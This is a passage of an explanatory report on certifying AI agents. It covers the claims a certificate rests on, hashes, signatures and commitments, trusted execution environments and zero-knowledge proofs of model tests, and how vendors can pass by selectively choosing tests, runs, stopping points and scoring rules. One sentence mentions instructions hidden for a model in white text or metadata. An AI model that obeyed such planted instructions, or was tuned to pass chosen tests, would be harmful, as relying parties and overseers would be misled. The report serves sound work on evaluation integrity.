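# Verifiable attestation, selective testing and incentives in the certification of AI agents

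## What an AI agent certificate claims and who stands behind it

An AI agent certificate is a document in which an outside body declares that a particular AI agent meets a standard for safety, security or reliability. Companies that sell agents pay for the certificate and show it to customers, insurers and regulators. The certificate is based on tests in which someone runs the agent through a set of scenarios, counts how often it misbehaves and compares the count with a limit.

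An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools, for instance by sending messages, running code or issuing refunds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The software around the model includes a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's output into actions and may hold an action back until a person approves it. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Two companies can therefore license the same model and end up with agents that behave quite differently. An agent's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour: the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message), the tools,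 the permissions, the memory and the guardrails, which are checks that block certain inputs or actions.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that finance has no shared way to describe or test how reliable a deployed agent is, so customers, boards and bank examiners depend on the deploying institution's account of itself. The model risk guidance that US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover agents.

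Firms that sell assessments report rising demand. The auditing firm Schellman writes in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that enterprise buyers increasingly include AI governance requirements in their vendor evaluations. A partner at Sensiba, another auditor, speaks of questions "that policies alone cannot settle". Fin, which sells customer-service agents, presents the certificate in its glossary page *AIUC-1 Certification* as a way to reduce friction in enterprise sales. All three companies earn more when buyers ask for certificates, so their claims about demand deserve some skepticism.

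### Who does what

The vendor builds or sells the agent and seeks the certificate. The attester runs the tests or signs for their results; it may be an auditor, a testing firm or the vendor itself. The certifier issues the certificate based on those results and other evidence. The relying party is whoever acts on the certificate, such as a shop that signs a contract, an insurer that sets a premium or a regulator that decides where to look next.

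Tarre (2026), in *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents*, reported that the automation company UiPath obtained a certificate in March 2026 under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents run by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). UiPath was the vendor, Schellman the auditor and AIUC the certifier. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate, as Sensiba explains to its clients. But according to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC also conducts the technical testing, which makes it an attester as well as the certifier.

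How much a relying party learns from a certificate depends partly on who tested the agent. Hsu and colleagues want the document to show this, and propose three levels. An "asserted" profile compiles the institution's own paperwork and settings, and nobody runs the agent. For a "validated" profile, the institution tests its own agent. For a "verified" profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the same testing tool. This last level adds only independence, so a weak set of tests still gives a weak result when an outsider runs it.

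### A refund agent that passes

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that handles refund requests for online shops. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, then pays the refund, refuses it or hands the case to a person. The certifier's standard allows unauthorised refunds (those the shop's policy forbids) in at most 5% of test cases.

The test scenarios fall into ten families of equal size, each with its own kind of request. In eight of them (late returns, damaged parcels and the like) the agent makes an unauthorised refund in 2% of cases. In the remaining two it does so in 30%. Say that in one of these the customer pastes in a forged approval from a manager, and in the other the customer breaks a large claim into several small ones. Over all ten families the rate is

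(8 × 2% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 10 = 7.6%

and the agent fails. On the eight easy families alone it scores 2% and passes comfortably. Every figure in that second report is true. Even one of the hard families would have sunk the agent, since nine families give 46 ÷ 9, or about 5.1%.

### Five claims behind one certificate

Vendors tend to word their certificates broadly. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software for auditors, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates" that its agents "operate safely". Nobody can check that claim as worded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses "our agent is safe" as the standard example of a claim that fails before anyone examines the records. To be auditable, a claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching the verdict.

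For a certificate that rests on test results, the broad sentence breaks down into five narrower claims:

1. **Computation:** the score follows correctly from the test runs.
2. **Identity:** the named agent, in the named configuration, produced those runs.
3. **Coverage:** the reported tests are all the tests that the attester or vendor ran.
4. **Representativeness:** the tests represent the agent's intended use.
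5. **Continuity:** the agent in service is still the one that the attester tested.

Any one of the five can fail while the other four hold. The simplest example is a failure of computation. Suppose the attester runs all ten families on the right agent, but the scoring script counts half of the unauthorised refunds as authorised. The reported rate is then 3.8% when the rate in the logs is 7.6%, and the agent passes because of the bug.

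A certificate's claim about an agent's identity fails if the vendor submits a version with a stricter system prompt than the one it sells. A product name does little to establish that the two are the same. Hsu and colleagues define a deployment's identity by its model version, the harness and its policies, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the time when all of these were in force. They treat a product in a sandbox with read-only credentials as a different risk from the same product with live credentials. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data flows. He advises buyers who find only "the agent" in the scope statement to assume that the certificate usually won't cover what they will use.

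Coverage and representativeness are easy to confuse, and the refund agent can fail either one. If the vendor runs all ten families but reports only eight, coverage fails because two sets of results are missing. If the vendor runs only the eight easy families and reports all of them, coverage is complete, but the tests don't represent the job.

Representativeness also depends on the mix of requests the agent will meet, which no test log contains. The 7.6% figure gives the hard families a fifth of the weight. In a shop where they make up one request in a hundred, the agent would make unauthorised refunds about 2.3% of the time, and it would exceed the 5% limit only if their share passed roughly 11%. The 7.6% is therefore the rate under one assumption about use, not simply the true rate that the vendor concealed. Fraudsters who discover which requests work will send more of them, which would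 raise the rate.

One response is to fit the tests to what the agent can do. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act with a user's account privileges, argues for task-specific certification that checks whether the agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that others can review. The standard would tighten when an agent moves from processing information to taking actions, and again when those actions are irreversible or financially material. A refund agent would face harder tests than a chatbot that explains the returns policy. Hsu and colleagues add floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that block a profile regardless of its average. A floor of 5% in every family would stop the refund agent, but only if the attester tested the hard families.

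Continuity can fail the day after the certificate arrives, for example if the vendor switches to a newer model or a shop gives the agent a tool that pays out store credit. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void a profile, including adding a more consequential class of action, removing a critical control, and changing the model or harness in a way that can alter tested behaviour. Continuity can also fail because staff behave differently, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the certified set-up requires staff to approve each refund. If the approval log shows them clicking "yes" within a second every time, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply, and the safeguard that the certifier took into account is gone.

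### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools recur in proposals to make these claims checkable.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different digest, and with an approved function it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen beforehand. If an attester publishes the hash of its refund scenarios, anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check whether it is the same file.

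A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the secret key with a hash of the file to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature provides assurance of where the data came from, assurance that nobody has altered it, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

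None of this reveals what the signer left out. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm hands over its agent's log of outgoing email. The log carries a valid signature, and each entry includes a hash of the one before. It records three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps a separate record, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signature is valid in all three cases. Similarly, a valid signature on a vendor's report covering eight families of scenarios doesn't show whether the vendor left any others out.

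A commitment fixes a hidden file in advance. The attester publishes a value, usually a hash of the file mixed with some random data so that outsiders cannot guess the contents by trial and error. Later it reveals the file and the random data, and anyone can recompute the value to check that it matches. An attester could commit to its refund scenarios on Monday, test the agent on Tuesday and reveal the scenarios on Wednesday. The vendor could not have studied the scenarios before the test or had the awkward ones swapped out once the results were in. A commitment does not show that the scenarios were well chosen, because an attester can commit to eight easy families of scenarios just as it can to ten.

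### Two meanings of attestation

Cryptographers and accountants both use the word attestation, for rather different things.

In the cryptographic sense, an attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, that a given computation on given inputs produced a given output. The vocabulary comes largely from computer security. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an attester that produces evidence about its own state, a verifier that appraises the evidence against a policy and known reference values, and a relying party that uses the result. The attester there is typically a device, but in a certification it is an organisation. Setting the policy takes judgement, and the document refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". Once the policy is set, the check can run automatically. For test runs,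 such statements can come from a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that signs for the code it ran, or from a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

An accountant who attests gives a professional opinion. *AT Section 101*, a standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, sets the rules. In an examination, which provides the highest level of assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a level that he or she professionally judges to be low, then states the conclusion as an opinion. Competent accountants will not always agree. The client or the company under examination selects the criteria, and the choice can matter a good deal. In the standard's example, one firm measures customer satisfaction by whether it resolved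 complaints, while another might count repeat purchases within three months.

An accountant's audit opinion can address whether the test criteria were adequate, which a cryptographic attestation cannot. The accountant has to consider whether the criteria omit any factor that would change the conclusion, and so has grounds to object to a refund test that includes no forged approvals. However, anyone can quickly recheck a signature, while parties relying on an audit opinion have to largely trust the accountant's judgement.

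### Where opinions divide

People disagree about what would make an AI agent's certificate worth relying on. Some think cryptographic attestation can make test results trustworthy. Others think the choice of tests matters more than proof of their results. A third group thinks markets and insurers can certify agents well. The most pessimistic think that if vendors choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers will come to serve vendors at the expense of relying parties.

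## The case for cryptographic attestation of test results

Vendors rarely let outsiders see a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, because a competitor who had them could run the model without paying to train it. Auditors also have reason to keep their tests secret, because a vendor who saw the questions could train a model on them. A buyer would need both the weights and the tests to recheck a certified score, and usually gets neither.

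The buyer therefore has to take someone's word for the score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A vendor could fine-tune a model for safety, even though this makes it perform somewhat worse, report the safety results, and then serve customers the version without the fine-tuning. A dishonest vendor could also make up the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that current audits rely on contracts or manual processes. An independent laboratory that signs confidentiality agreements with both sides may be good enough, but only for people who trust the laboratory, its staff and the company whose computers it rents.

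Advocates of cryptographic attestation argue that it would let strangers check a score without trusting anyone involved, while the vendor and the auditor both keep their secrets. Either the test runs inside a sealed processor that signs a record of what it ran, or the score comes with a mathematical proof. Schnabl and colleagues also expect attestation to shift the cost of testing from underfunded regulators to developers, and to catch honest mistakes, such as mixed-up results or the wrong model version going into service.

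### A test inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading it. When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how to check that signature from elsewhere, which is called remote attestation. The checker sends a random number and receives a signed report. It then verifies that the signature traces back to the maker, that the measurement matches software it already trusts, and that the report contains the random number, which rules out replaying an old report.

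Schnabl and colleagues build a safety test on top of this. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the test data. The rest goes as follows:

1. If the model is too big for the TEE, the vendor can have it shrunk. A first TEE receives the encrypted model and quantizes it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. A vendor whose model fits can skip this step.
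2. A fresh TEE starts up for the test. It creates a secret key and a matching public key, and attests to its software and the public key together.
3. The vendor and the auditor each check that attestation. The vendor then encrypts the model, and the auditor the tests, so that only this TEE can open them.
4. The TEE runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps both from tampering with the rest of the TEE, and obtains a single overall score.
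5. The TEE signs a statement that ties the hash of the model and the hash of the tests to the score. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
6. Later, someone wants to use the tested model. Another TEE fetches the statement from the log and loads the vendor's model, but shuts down if the hash doesn't match. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signature that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

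A user who receives a harmful answer could take that last signature to the regulator as evidence that a model with a good score produced the answer.

According to the paper's text, the signature in step 5 covers the score, but in the pseudocode the TEE signs only the two hashes and publishes the score next to them. If someone built the system from the pseudocode, anyone able to alter the message on its way to the log could change a score of 51% to 91% without invalidating the signature. This is easy to fix by having the TEE sign the score along with the hashes, but relying parties should check what a signature covers before they rely on it.

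In step 1, the signed statement proves that the small model came from the large one, but hashes can't establish that the two behave alike. This matters because Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a vendor could deploy the large model while convincing others that the test of the small one is a valid approximation. In the paper's runs, a version with 4 bits per weight did nearly as well on multiple-choice questions as one with 8 bits (56.2% against 57.5%, leaving out unreadable answers). That is reassuring about multiple-choice questions, but a shop can learn little from it about how each version would treat a forged approval from a manager.

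### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. It had to run the model on ordinary processors instead of a graphics processor (GPU). They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and attempts to provoke toxic language. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

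| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). The enclave cost about twice as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needs a larger machine for the same number of working cores.

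The enclave probably didn't make the model less accurate, since the gap between 51.4% and 52.6% is well within sampling error for 500 questions. The paper attributes the larger gap with the GPU version to lower precision and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can consider at once).

Vendors could afford to pay 48 times as much per token because a certification test runs only occasionally. If the refund agent goes through 1,000 scenarios and writes 2,000 tokens in each, those two million tokens would cost $116 in the enclave and $2.40 on the GPU, and hardly any vendor would give up a certificate over $116. Time is a bigger problem, since one enclave would need over 12 days and the GPU less than three hours, although several enclaves could share the work. Memory is the main obstacle, because the enclave couldn't hold a large model at all.

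TEEs that include GPUs should help. Nvidia's H100 GPU supports them, and Schnabl and colleagues forecast that a production system might cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference. At the time of their forecast, a TEE could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require. Some companies already run language models in TEEs. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that does so and publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt it has approved. In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in which a server releases keys only to machines whose measured start-up is as expected. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, they described it as "just a sketch of our research".

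### Proving a score without special hardware

In South and colleagues' system, the vendor runs the test without the sealed processor and produces a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

The vendor turns the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the model's calculation is right. A set-up procedure produces two keys from the circuit, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The vendor then runs the model on each test question and uses the large key to prove that weights with a particular hash produce that answer to that question. The questions, answers and hash are public. The weights stay private, although the circuit reveals the general type of model.

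The vendor still has to turn hundreds of proofs into a score. The simplest way is to publish them all, so that anyone can check them and count the correct answers. Outsiders can also look for things the vendor didn't report. If the refund agent's results were published this way, a buyer could work out the rate of unauthorised refunds in each family of scenarios. But competitors could also train a copycat model on the published answers. A vendor who worries about this can make one further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the average score, but then the buyer can't work out the rate for each family.

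South and colleagues demonstrated their system only on very small models. They needed 2,781 seconds and a 219-gigabyte proving key to prove a single token from a 250,000-weight version of nanoGPT, a teaching model. At that speed, proving the answers to a test of 500 multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer, would take 16 days on one machine. The model in the Nitro prototype is some 30,000 times larger. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

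### Proofs for large models

Other proof systems could already handle much larger models in 2024. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference when outputs vary, cites a time of 803 seconds for one of them, zkLLM, to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the prover can instead wait until the reply is finished, feed the prompt and reply through the model together, and prove all the token choices in one pass.

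In April 2026 Bicakci still considered proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November two systems could produce proofs for models of that size on a single GPU. One is Solberg's own system, Sable, and the other is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source research code. The FlashProve figures below are Anthropic's own measurements, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

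| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving compared with ordinary inference | 41–50 times the computing time | 72–94 times the GPU time |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
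| Keeps weights secret | No | Yes |

The two overheads have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is the more efficient system. Proving has become much faster, though. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says a predecessor called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate of about 110 tokens a second, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

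These costs look affordable for a certificate. Sable proves a text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. A thousand refund scenarios of that length would take one GPU four or five days and cost about $275 at the GPU prices Solberg uses. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each exposes a few of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let an outsider reconstruct them all. Vendors with secret weights would need FlashProve or something like it, and would have to fit each test into 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a short exchange with a customer, but an agent can easily exceed it by reading a single web page.

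Both systems also prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one vendors normally run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and their rounding depends on the order in which the GPU adds them, which can change with the number of requests it is handling. A proof needs one right answer at every step, so both systems replace the floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the conversion lowered scores on a standard multiple-choice benchmark by up to 1.6 percentage points.

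Small differences like these add up over a whole reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model picks a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If the differences were independent, the probability that a 100-token reply would match throughout would be 0.932^100, or about 0.09%. This is consistent with Ticong's report, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A vendor who wants to use a proved score to sell an agent should therefore serve the whole-number version too.

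Some checks are faster but give less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to every intermediate value of the calculation and then reveals only the values along a path through the network, so the check covers only that part of the calculation. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a full pass through a model with 7 billion parameters.

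### What each method guarantees, and on what trust

A successful remote attestation shows that a genuine chip from a particular maker ran particular software, and that this software linked a particular model and set of tests to a score. It does not show that the software was any good. If the scoring script counts half of the unauthorised refunds as authorised, as in the earlier example, a TEE would run it as written and sign the false rate of 3.8%. Somebody has to read the script to find the bug, and under Attestable Audits only the auditor and the regulator can, because the test code is confidential. Anyone else sees only a hash and a score, and has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge whether the hidden test was sensible. South and colleagues concede much the same about proofs on private benchmarks, whose results they call "information-free in a vacuum".

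Remote attestation also requires trust in the hardware maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could sign a valid attestation for software that never ran. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, acknowledges that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

The hardware can fail too. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on TEEs that exploit information leaking from encrypted memory, malicious interrupts, and memory addresses manipulated to refer to the same place. Because a measurement identifies the exact software that ran, relying parties can at least stop accepting attestations from versions with a known flaw. The certifier would then have to repeat the test or withdraw the certificate.

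It also matters who controls the machine. Schnabl and colleagues count on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access, but according to noze, Nvidia's own documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protection. A vendor that runs the test in its own data centre has both physical access and a motive to cheat, so it is better to run the test on someone else's machines. Another safeguard is to repeat the test on hardware from several makers. A relying party can then choose which maker to trust, or insist that all the results agree. However, this makes it harder to keep the weights and the tests secret, because a single broken TEE is enough to leak them.

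Finally, someone has to decide which measurements are acceptable. Bicakci's design for a grant agency publishes the list of approved models and scoring rules in a transparency log. If the agency under scrutiny maintains the list itself, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian. A vendor that decides which version of its agent counts as genuine has the same conflict.

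A mathematical proof removes the hardware maker from the picture. The relying party depends on the proof system's soundness, which means that nobody can make a convincing proof of a false statement except with negligible probability. Sable illustrates where that probability comes from. The prover first commits to every number in the calculation. The checker's random numbers then combine all the equations into one polynomial, which is zero everywhere if every equation holds. If even one equation fails, the polynomial is zero at only a small share of points, and a random point will almost certainly expose the error. For 2^n equations, the chance of missing it is at most

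n ÷ |F|

where |F| is the number of values that each random number can take. A trillion equations correspond to n of about 40, and in Sable |F| is about 2^124, so the chance is below one in 10^35. Other steps of the protocol are weaker, and Solberg puts the overall error at about 2^−103, or one in 10^31. A cheat can try repeatedly in private, but no realistic number of attempts makes success likely.

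Mistakes in design or programming are a bigger worry than bad luck. The numbers in Sable's equations start again at zero after about 2.1 billion, like hours on a clock. An equation can therefore hold in this arithmetic but be false in ordinary arithmetic, which would let a dishonest vendor change the calculation and still pass the check. Solberg sets limits on every quantity to prevent this, and tested forgeries that the checker would have accepted if certain limits had been looser. FlashProve's developers went further and verified their protocol with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Infobae also notes that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the secret weights.

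South and colleagues' system also needs a trusted set-up. Creating its public parameters generates secret values, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute in turn, and the set-up is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

For vendors with secret weights, TEEs are currently more practical than proofs. They run a model with its usual arithmetic, and the method itself does not limit them to short texts. Proofs suit relying parties who distrust whoever controls the machine, if the vendor is willing to serve a model that uses whole-number arithmetic.

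Either way, people have to agree on the exact form of the inputs. Two copies of the same refund request with different line breaks have different hashes, so they look like unrelated files. A more serious problem is that a human reviewer and the model can read different things in the same file. For example, a grant applicant can hide instructions to the model in white text or in a document's metadata. Bicakci deals with this by hashing the original file, removing whatever a reader can't see, and hashing the cleaned version as well. Auditors can repeat the cleaning and confirm that nobody removed anything that mattered. No set of cleaning rules will catch every trick, as Bicakci acknowledges. Sable's proofs refer to numbered tokens, so users have to convert their own text into tokens and confirm that the proof is about the same sequence.

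### Why agents are harder

The tests so far are questions and answers in which a fixed model responds to a fixed prompt. An agent's behaviour also depends on the rest of its configuration and on what its tools return.

The attester therefore has to hash more than the weights. A TEE can measure the system prompt, permissions and other settings along with the model, as Bicakci's design does for the prompt and the scoring rules. Memory is harder to handle because many agents are supposed to remember earlier conversations, whereas Schnabl and colleagues start a fresh TEE for each session so that nothing carries over from one user to the next. The attester would have to load a saved memory as an input and hash it, and the score would apply to an agent with that memory.

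Agents also vary from run to run because most model services pick each token partly at random. An agent that refuses a fraudulent refund in one run may pay it in the next. A signature can still tie an outcome to a particular machine and model, but Sokolov points out that outsiders can't expect to get the same result by rerunning the model unless they have the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and an identical arithmetic set-up. Sable handles this by deriving its random numbers from a value that the user supplies, so the server can't choose them, and by proving that each token follows from them. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling. Even with perfect records, a single run of a variable agent is weak evidence, so an attester has to repeat each scenario and report how often the agent fails.

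The hardest problem is that tools and websites lie outside the enclave. When the refund agent looks up an order, the TEE can record the query and the reply, but it can't verify whether the reply came from the shop's real database or from a stand-in that the vendor set up to make the agent's job easy. If the agent calls a payment service and receives the message "refund complete", the record shows the message but doesn't show whether the money moved. A proof has the same limitation, because it verifies the model's calculation but not the tool's reply.

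The attester could run a simulated shop, customer database and payment service inside the enclave as part of the test code. The hash would then cover everything the agent interacts with, and other attesters could repeat the test under the same conditions. However, the score would measure the agent's behaviour only in the simulation. This trade-off is reasonable for a refund agent, because its few tools are easy to simulate, but poor for an agent that browses the open web.

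Sokolov instead combines two records. The agent's software keeps a signed log of each action, who authorised it and how it turned out, while the hardware attests to the state of the machine that wrote the log. Neither is enough alone, because altered software can sign a log that looks correct. In a small trial, the checker detected when Sokolov swapped the model's measurement, replayed an old attestation or substituted a false outcome. But the trial used an emulated security chip and an invented log, so it shows only that the parts work together, not that they would work on real hardware. Even a complete version would establish only what the agent's machine sent and received.

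Many vendors face a more basic obstacle because their agents rely on a model that another company hosts. These vendors can't load the weights into a TEE or prove anything about them. They can attest to their own part, such as the system prompt and the guardrails, but they have to take the host's word about the model. Solberg notes that a client of a hosted model receives text "and nothing else", and can't tell whether the host used a cheaper model or a more heavily compressed one.

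The host would have to supply an attestation or a proof with every reply, and the vendor's attestation would have to link them all. Bicakci lists this kind of chaining across several stages as future work. Secrecy can also be an obstacle. A Sable proof covers the full text the model read, so the checker has to see the system prompt, which many vendors treat as a trade secret.

Some hosts, including Azure, have begun to move in this direction. FlashProve's developers also intended it to let outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. But Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic will add FlashProve to its commercial Claude services, and the published code is not maintained. For now, according to noze, the best evidence a company can usually show an auditor about a hosted model is a log of its requests. On Amazon Bedrock, a large hosting service, that logging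 is off unless the customer turns it on.

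## The case that chosen tests can mislead even when every result is true

Suppose attestation worked perfectly, so that the proof or the sealed processor covered the agent's whole configuration, the simulated shop behaved like a real one, and nobody could forge a score. The vendor of the refund agent could still get its certificate without fixing anything, by choosing which true results the certifier and the buyers see.

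People who worry about selective testing think attestation covers too little of the process, though they don't object to attestation itself. It applies only after someone has decided to run a particular test, and it stops before someone decides whether to publish the result. Selective testing happens in those two decisions, when a vendor or attester picks tests, runs, versions or settings because of how they make the agent look.

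### Seven things to choose

| Choice | What the refund agent's vendor might do |
|---|---|
| Test families | Run the eight easy families and leave out forged approvals and split claims |
| Number of attempts | Run the whole test ten times and report the best run |
| Agent version | Test a dozen system prompts and submit the one with the highest score |
| Settings | Require human approval for large refunds during the test, then make it optional for customers |
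| Stopping time | Watch the results come in and stop while the failure rate is below 5% |
| Scoring rule | Ignore unauthorised refunds of less than €10 |
| Validator | Approach three testing firms and hire the one with the least devious simulated customers |

Every row is compatible with a valid attestation of the run that the vendor reports.

The scoring rule is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent goes through 1,000 scenarios from all ten families and makes 76 unauthorised refunds, 30 of them under €10. If the rule ignores refunds under €10, the reported rate is 4.6% instead of 7.6%, and the agent passes. Some shops might agree with the rule, since chasing a €9 refund can cost more than it recovers.

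Most of the other choices can have legitimate reasons too. A developer has to try several system prompts to find a good one, and scenarios about damaged parcels are irrelevant to a shop that sells downloads. So a buyer who learns that the vendor made a choice still can't easily tell whether it was made to get a better result. The choices also multiply, so a vendor who tries three scoring rules, four settings and five system prompts in every combination has 60 true results to pick from and needs only one that passes.

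### A hash fixes the tests but hides them

If an attester publishes only the hash of its secret tests, buyers know that the tests are fixed but not what they are. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters whether the tests contain eight families of scenarios or ten, and the string doesn't show whether the scenarios include forged approvals.

Two vendors might each present a valid attested result, one with a hash and a failure rate of 2%, the other with a different hash and a failure rate of 7.6%. The first vendor may have a better agent or an easier test, and a buyer who has only the hashes can't tell which.

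A vendor can also commit to several test sets and reveal only one. Suppose it publishes the hashes of twenty secret test sets on Monday, under different names, runs all twenty on Tuesday and reveals only the set with the best result on Wednesday. That set will match its hash, and the hash will be correctly dated. A transparency log would expose the selection only if every run had to be logged under the vendor's name, and even then the vendor could try the tests on its own machines first.

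### Ten attempts at one test

Repetition alone can get a weak agent through. Take an agent that handles 90% of scenarios correctly and a test of 100 scenarios with a pass mark of 95. If the scenarios are independent of one another, the agent passes when it makes at most five mistakes, which has probability

Σ (k = 0 to 5) C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100−k) ≈ 5.8%

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k scenarios go wrong. So the test is fairly good at rejecting this agent. If the vendor can make ten independent attempts and report the best, the chance that at least one passes is

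1 − (1 − 0.058)^10 ≈ 45%.

With 12 attempts the vendor is more likely than not to pass, and with 51 the chance is about 95%.

Suppose half the agents succeed 97% of the time and the other half 90%. In a single attempt, about 92% of the better agents and 5.8% of the weaker ones pass, so a buyer who sees a pass can be 94% confident that the agent is one of the better ones. If every vendor makes up to ten attempts without telling buyers, nearly all the better agents pass, but so do 45% of the weaker ones, and the buyer can be only 69% confident.

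Choosing when to stop a single run can be just as misleading. Suppose the vendor of the 90% agent runs at most 100 scenarios, checks the score after each one from the twentieth onwards, and stops as soon as the agent has succeeded in at least 95% of them. The vendor gets a passing score about 45% of the time, the same as with ten full attempts. Most of these passes come from stopping at 20 scenarios, when the agent can fail once and still score 95%.

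Repeating a test helps a vendor only if the results vary. An agent that always fails the same ten scenarios and passes the other ninety will score 90 every time, so its vendor could raise the score only by replacing the scenarios or changing the agent. Bigger tests also make repetition much less useful. With 1,000 scenarios and a pass mark of 950, a 90% agent has less than a one in 100 million chance of passing per attempt, so even ten attempts give it almost no chance. But a bigger test doesn't protect against a poor choice of families, because a million more cases from the refund agent's eight easy families would only confirm the 2% figure.

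### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that companies use such freedom comes from a leaderboard for language models. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If one model leads another by d points, the chance that it wins a vote between them is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

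so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

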